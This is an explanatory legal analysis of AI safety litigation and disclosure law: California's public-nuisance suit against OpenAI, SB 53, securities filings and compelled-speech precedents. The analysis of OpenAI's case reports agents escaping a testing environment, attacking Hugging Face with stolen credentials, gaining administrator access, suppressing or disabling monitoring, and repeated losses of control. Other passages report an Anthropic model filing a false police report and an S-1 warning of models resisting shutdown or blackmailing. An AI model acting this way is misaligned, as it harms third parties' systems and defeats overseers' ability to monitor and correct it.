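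The caption of Bonta's lawsuit a year later cites consumer and nuisance law but not the agreement. If the committee's duties cover models still in testing, the state could ask what the committee knew about the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). **No court has tested any of the state's allegations.**

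California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The dispute is about whether OpenAI should have prevented it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it puts in public versions, and tested them in an environment they could escape.

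According to the state, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says these statements misled customers and the public. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has said it learned of the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

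The complaint also describes attacks on software repositories, public websites and foreign government databases, and one on OpenAI itself, in which agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

California cites OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A competitor may have a lower figure because it searched less thoroughly.

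Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before he sued. He alleges that OpenAI has since "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge can settle this dispute more easily than most of the case by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

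The state wants injunctions, restitution, penalties and disgorgement of OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK reports that the penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for one violation. If it counted each misleading communication to a customer, as in the Johnson & Johnson case, the total could be far higher. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

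### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had since July published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Reuters reports that OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September and promised to err on the side of transparency. The company has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

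As Pusateri says, other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, but that wouldn't excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI. His reply also doesn't establish whether OpenAI's assurances before July were accurate.

OpenAI may have a better argument based on its earlier disclosures. It had already admitted the limits of its internal monitoring in its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could argue that nobody who had read the card would have believed in constant oversight. The state could answer that few customers read system cards, and that the passage proves OpenAI knew about the weakness. Both arguments are inferences, and much will depend on the exact wording, date and audience of each assurance.

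### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

Under California law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood. For this claim, the state has to show that the interference is substantial and that the harm outweighs the social value of OpenAI's conduct. It doesn't have to show that a statement was false. The remedy is abatement, or removal of the nuisance.

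Californian courts have extended public nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and they eventually settled for $305 million. Bonta can argue that unsafe testing also exposes a whole community to a known danger. The state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

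However, lead paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, whereas the attack on Hugging Face has ended. OpenAI could say that it has fixed its testing environment, leaving nothing to abate. The state answers that the incidents have continued and that similar testing still threatens anything connected to the internet. If a court accepted that, California could challenge dangerous testing even by a company that had disclosed everything, which it cannot do under SB 53.

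### How SB 53 would apply to the same facts

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. SB 53 does not appear in the caption, the complaint's introduction, or press accounts of the claims. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 to show that a business practice was "unlawful".

The table applies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the allegations. The answers are inferences because no court or official appears to have applied the act to these events.

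| Alleged event | Did SB 53 require an incident report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Doubtful | Nobody has reported an injury or catastrophic damage, so only the heading on models that deceive their developer could apply |
| Agents took non-public data from Australian government websites | Probably not | The known facts concern access to data, not injury or deception of OpenAI |
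| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems | Possibly | It depends on whether they deceived OpenAI. Even access to model weights counts only if death or injury follows |
| Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Quite possibly | This concerns OpenAI's own monitoring, but the agents must actually have used deception, and the risk must have been serious enough |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Mostly not | Loss of control counts by itself only if it causes death or bodily injury |

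OpenAI may have reported some of these events anyway. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't infer from silence that it filed none.

The false-statement clause fits the allegations better. OpenAI's claims about monitoring and secure testing arguably describe how it manages catastrophic risk, because the act's definition of that risk covers loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks. OpenAI could object that it was describing ordinary security, and that an attack on one company falls far short of a catastrophe. It could also argue that its statements were honest and reasonable. Missed warnings would weaken that defence, but only for statements made after the warnings appeared.

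SB 53 covers only statements made since it took effect in January 2026, while Bonta describes assurances going back years. The Unfair Competition Law normally allows claims about conduct in the previous four years, so the state can challenge many more statements under it.

He claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies. That would directly violate SB 53 only if those policies were part of OpenAI's legal framework, and OpenAI says that framework is the separate document it announced in May.

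SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to publish the full list of losses of control. If Bonta's allegations are accurate, a developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to tell the public about most of them.

### Florida and the other plaintiffs

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The case relies partly on Florida's deceptive practices act. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and child-friendly while knowing that it was unsafe. The state wants an injunction, damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation. As of early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on the injunction.

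Altman is personally a defendant, although nobody required him to sign a safety certification. Consumer law can sometimes hold executives liable for a deception they took part in or controlled. Florida must prove his role, whereas a signed certification would have established part of it in advance.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, Reuters reports. SB 53 does not cover most of these harms because they do not meet its definition of catastrophic. Consumer law suits them better than it suits a hidden weakness in a developer's testing, because customers experience them directly.

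On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order and accuses the companies of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models. Besides OpenAI's incidents, it cites cases in which one Anthropic model made a false report to Philadelphia's police and another accessed Georgia vote counts that were behind a paywall.

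The nonprofits must show that they lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits will find it much harder to persuade a judge to restrain most of an industry.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Supporters of the suit can fairly say that a company should answer for risks it knows about, but a lawyer at another developer may conclude that its chief executive should stop giving such estimates. Lawsuits like this one could therefore discourage honest warnings even more than SB 53's false-statement clause does, because the plaintiffs here rely on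 the warnings being true.

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law becomes much stricter when a company offers shares to the public. Investors can then sue over even an honest material error in its registration statement, which for American companies is usually a Form S-1. The directors, the executives who sign the statement and the banks that underwrite the offering are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. This liability gives several wealthy outsiders a financial reason to check what the company wrote, and AI disclosure rules have no equivalent.

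Securities law protects investors. Damages depend on how far the share price fell, so a false safety claim that never affects the price may cost the company nothing, even if it endangers other people.

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

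Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, addresses the same dangers by setting procedures for when the company writes risk reports, what they contain, and how it chooses outside reviewers and gives them access. In the S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The two documents are consistent, because a company can follow a careful procedure that still proves too slow, but anyone relying on the policy would want to know about the warning.

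Anthropic's policy and its S-1 filing also seem consistent about slowing down. The policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and since February Anthropic has no longer promised to pause when it lacks a significant lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only alongside the rest of the industry.

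He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. The page count is weak evidence against that criticism, since risk sections in annual reports have long grown by repetition. However, a company selling shares has reasons to exaggerate danger as well as to minimize it. Warnings help protect it from lawsuits, and describing a technology as dangerous can make it sound valuable.

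Investors' lawyers will look closely at risks that a company says "could" happen, because federal appeals courts in California have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, including Facebook in a 2023 case over the misuse of users' data. Anthropic has reduced this danger by citing recent cybersecurity incidents in its filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic has also kept revising the filing, and in a 10 November amendment, which the nonprofits quote in their complaint, it warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

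OpenAI submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 8 June, and no public version appears to have followed. Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish the filing at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors. Bonta's office could then compare what OpenAI tells investors about its losses of control with its answers to the subpoenas.

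## Can a state lawfully compel these statements?

The First Amendment limits the power of American governments to compel speech, including speech by companies. A developer that objects to a disclosure duty can therefore ask a federal court to block it. The developer can also argue that the state is taking its trade secrets without paying, or that federal law overrides the state's. By early December 2026 no developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so the best guide to how courts would rule is how they have treated other compelled statements, including the training-data summaries that xAI is challenging in California.

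### From a lawyer's advertisement to a clinic's notice

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law need only directly advance a substantial government interest without burdening more speech than necessary.

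The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. Under this test, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what an advertiser offers, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception, such as public health.

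The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed, which was a true statement about themselves. They also won, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice and required it in large type and in as many as 13 languages. But the Court said it did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, and California would quote that passage in defence of an AI safety law.

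### When the state supplies the vocabulary

The conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, concerned government-prescribed wording. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that could not rule this out had to report, and state on its website, that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014, and again in 2015 after reconsidering the case, a divided federal appeals court in Washington held that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. The majority thought the requirement forced companies to confess moral guilt for the war. The dissenting judge replied that the statute defined the phrase, so it was a factual label, and companies could add their own explanation. The court left the duty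 to investigate in place.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to SB 53 because it concerned reports about a company's own policies. A California law required large social networks to tell the Attorney General twice a year how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state argued that this was transparency about a product. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that reporting on these categories made a company take a position on contested questions in the state's terms. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed. California later settled and gave up those parts of the law.

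### What the climate ruling adds

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two Californian climate laws from 2023. SB 253, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

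| What a company must report | Type of speech | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | Commercial | Probably lawful |
| Emissions of its suppliers, customers and other third parties (Scope 3) | Not commercial | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks (SB 261) | Not commercial | Probably unconstitutional |

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the Ninth Circuit compared Scope 1 and 2 disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions can signal lower returns. It also relied on studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The court thought Scope 3 figures, which come from other companies or from industry averages, were too inaccurate and too remote from investors' decisions.

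The court disagreed with California's claim that SB 261 was neutral. Mondaq's *What's Next For SB 253 And SB 261?* (2026) reports that California argued companies only had to describe what they were doing about climate change, without giving a view on climate policy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 would require a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence its strategy.

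The ruling is preliminary and may not last. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. He argued that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). The deadline to ask for a rehearing was 23 November, and it is unclear whether either side asked for one.

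### A score, an opinion and a warning

Suppose California required Tarnbrook, the invented developer, to publish three statements about its model Tarn 4. No court has ruled on anything similar, so how the cases apply to these statements is an inference.

| Required statement | Closest precedent | The state's chances |
|---|---|---|
| "Tarn 4 scored 71% on our virology test. Our limit is 60%." | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Good |
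| "We consider the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable because…" | SB 261 | Uncertain |
| "WARNING: This model could contribute to mass deaths." | The conflict-minerals sentence | Poor |

The score is a fact about Tarnbrook's own product, which helps the state even more than emissions figures did. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel on an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report price information. The court's summary, reprinted in a Supreme Court petition by the industry group PhRMA (2026), describes economic facts about a particular drug on the market as commercial speech. Tarnbrook could object that a test score depends on debatable choices about how to run the test. The state could answer that Tarnbrook made those choices and set the limit, though that answer would be weaker if the state had chosen the test. The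 state's whole argument would also be weaker for a model used only inside the company, because no customer is deciding whether to buy it.

The opinion is harder to defend. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could argue that the state is making it discuss a political controversy in the state's terms, as in *X Corp*. Parts of SB 53 are open to this argument because a safety framework must describe how the developer assesses "catastrophic risk", a term the legislature defined. The state's best reply is that the framework concerns the developer's own product and sets out procedures the developer must then follow, while SB 261 required companies to speculate about the effects of a worldwide problem. A developer may also write that it considers the danger remote. These points are stronger for the procedures in a framework than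 for a required conclusion about whether the risk is acceptable.

Whether a state can require a prescribed warning depends mostly on how settled the science is. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to review decisions upholding graphic warnings on cigarettes. By contrast, in 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which one international agency considered probably carcinogenic but most regulators did not. Predictions of AI catastrophe look more like the glyphosate warning. The state could point out that developers issue similar warnings themselves, as Anthropic did in its share-offering documents, but choosing to give a warning is different from being required to give one in the government's words.

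A narrower statement would be easier to defend. If Tarnbrook had to publish that it had released Tarn 4 without a safeguard its framework requires, the claim would be factual and easy to prove. But it would still sound like a confession, which was the problem in the conflict-minerals case. Requiring Tarnbrook to state only whether the safeguard was "in place" or "not in place" would convey the same fact with less legal risk.

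SB 261 fared worse in court than a requirement to report emissions in a table, even though it let companies answer in their own words. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) had identified this distinction between standardized facts and narrative judgement after the January hearing. The closed answers that are hardest to evade may therefore also be the easiest to defend in court.

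A developer's duty to follow its own framework mainly regulates conduct, so compelled-speech cases have little bearing on it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is safe from a First Amendment challenge when it covers claims made to customers, because the amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The ban is more open to challenge if the state applies it to a chief executive's podcast remarks about extinction, which a court might treat as political speech.

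### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in late December 2025, days before the law on training-data summaries (AB 2013) took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists the company's claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the outcome depends largely on what the owner could reasonably expect when it gave the government its data. A company could claim compensation if it had received a legal promise of secrecy, but not if it knew disclosure was possible. xAI has a reasonable argument under this test because AB 2013 applies to systems released since January 2022, more than two years before the legislature passed it.

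xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, were all trade secrets. It said that OpenAI would "almost certainly" acquire an important dataset if it learned that xAI was using it, and that disclosure could reduce the value of its secrets to zero, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews.

On free speech, xAI argued that California wanted to expose supposedly biased data and so influence the output of xAI's models. It also argued for a narrower reading of *Zauderer* that would cover only deceptive advertising or speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this reading would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

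California answered that the law gives the public useful information about products on the market. Judge Jesus Bernal largely accepted this when he refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, he thought customers deciding whether to rely on a model for medical questions might want to know whether its developer had used certain medical data. The remark about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and the statute does not mention bias.

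Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own secrets "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but this was not enough to suspend the law in the meantime.

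xAI also established that it could sue before the state tried to enforce anything. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that California had declined to rule out enforcement against the company, and the court treated this as a credible threat. A developer could probably challenge SB 53 in the same way, without first breaking it.

xAI appealed. In July, California told the Ninth Circuit that the law served "an important governmental interest", Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reports. The free-speech organization behind Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supported the state, arguing that transparency laws can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems. The court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026),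 in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The climate ruling probably helps California, because most of AB 2013's twelve items are facts about the developer's own work.

The vagueness of other companies' disclosures may also help the state. OpenAI posted only a few broad categories, and if those satisfy AB 2013, xAI can hardly claim that compliance would reveal its secrets. A legislature that demanded the names and sizes of individual datasets would learn much more, but it would also give xAI a much better case.

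SB 53 is less exposed to this argument. It lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve", and it applies to reports written after the law existed.

### What an executive order can do

Congress can override, or pre-empt, the state disclosure acts because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president cannot do so alone. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, instead uses the executive's existing powers. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also singled out laws that compel disclosure in ways that might violate the First Amendment, so the administration would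 probably cite the cases described above.

To win a lawsuit, the task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Federal agencies can sometimes pre-empt state law with their own rules, but only within powers that Congress has given them. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. EPIC has the better argument if the Commission can cite only its general ban on deception, because truthful safety reports do not obviously obstruct that ban.

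The administration has had more success with pressure than with court rulings. The Justice Department and xAI challenged Colorado's act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge ruled. In Utah, a bill much like SB 53 died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have kept their laws, and the task force does not appear to have sued over any of them.

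### Congress and the national standard

Congress has considered several ways to override state AI laws and has enacted none of them.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
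| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| November 2026 | Planned revision of the FRONTIER Act | States could keep rules that protect people more than the federal law does |

The FRONTIER Act would set federal requirements as well as limit state ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. California and New York do not require the audit. The word "new" in the July text leaves it unclear whether the Act would preempt SB 53 or only stop California from adding requirements, such as a fixed statement format.

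Industry's best argument is that developers sell the same model in every state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because the three state acts are very similar and apply mainly to large companies.

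Supporters of state laws argue that Congress acts too slowly. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI developers while preserving state oversight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). The best argument for state laws is that SB 53 and its successors are already in force or about to be, while a federal standard is still a proposal.

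Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan outlined the November version, so it may have better prospects. A federal minimum would still produce disputes. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a court could struggle to decide whether a short form with closed answers protects people more than a long federal report.

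### Drafting a law that survives

To reduce these risks, a drafter would begin with facts about the developer's own conduct: which test it ran, the score, its limit, and whether each required safeguard was in place on the release date. The form should use neutral words and let the company add an explanation. It should not make the company declare its product dangerous or adopt the state's view of how much risk society should accept. If the legislature wants a developer's opinion, it could require a copy of any assessment the developer has already made. That is still compelled disclosure, but the developer would not have to form a view to comply.

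The legislature also needs evidence. In the climate case, California claimed that it was preventing misleading statements by companies, but the court rejected this because the record did not show a general problem. A legislature that relied only on the possibility of AI catastrophe would risk the same result. It could instead document safety claims that proved wrong, incidents that developers did not disclose, and the almost empty summaries that some developers posted under AB 2013.

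A law can let developers give sensitive details to an agency in confidence. This mainly answers the trade-secret argument, because confidentiality preserves a secret's value. It helps less with the compelled-speech argument, since the company is still forced to write to an official. Confidentiality also keeps information from the public, so the drafter should reserve it for material such as methods of defeating a safeguard, and keep scores and dates public. Applying the law only to future models would give developers fair notice and further weaken a claim for compensation.

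Finally, each duty should be able to stand alone. SB 253 has a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one provision. The Ninth Circuit still sent the question of severability back to the trial judge, and the lawful emissions reports could be struck down along with the unlawful ones. California courts also ask whether the remaining text works without the missing part and whether the legislature would have passed it separately. An AI law should therefore put the factual form in its own section, with its own penalty. It should also separate the duty to write and follow a safety framework from the duty to publish it, so that a developer that won the right not to publish would still have to write and follow one.
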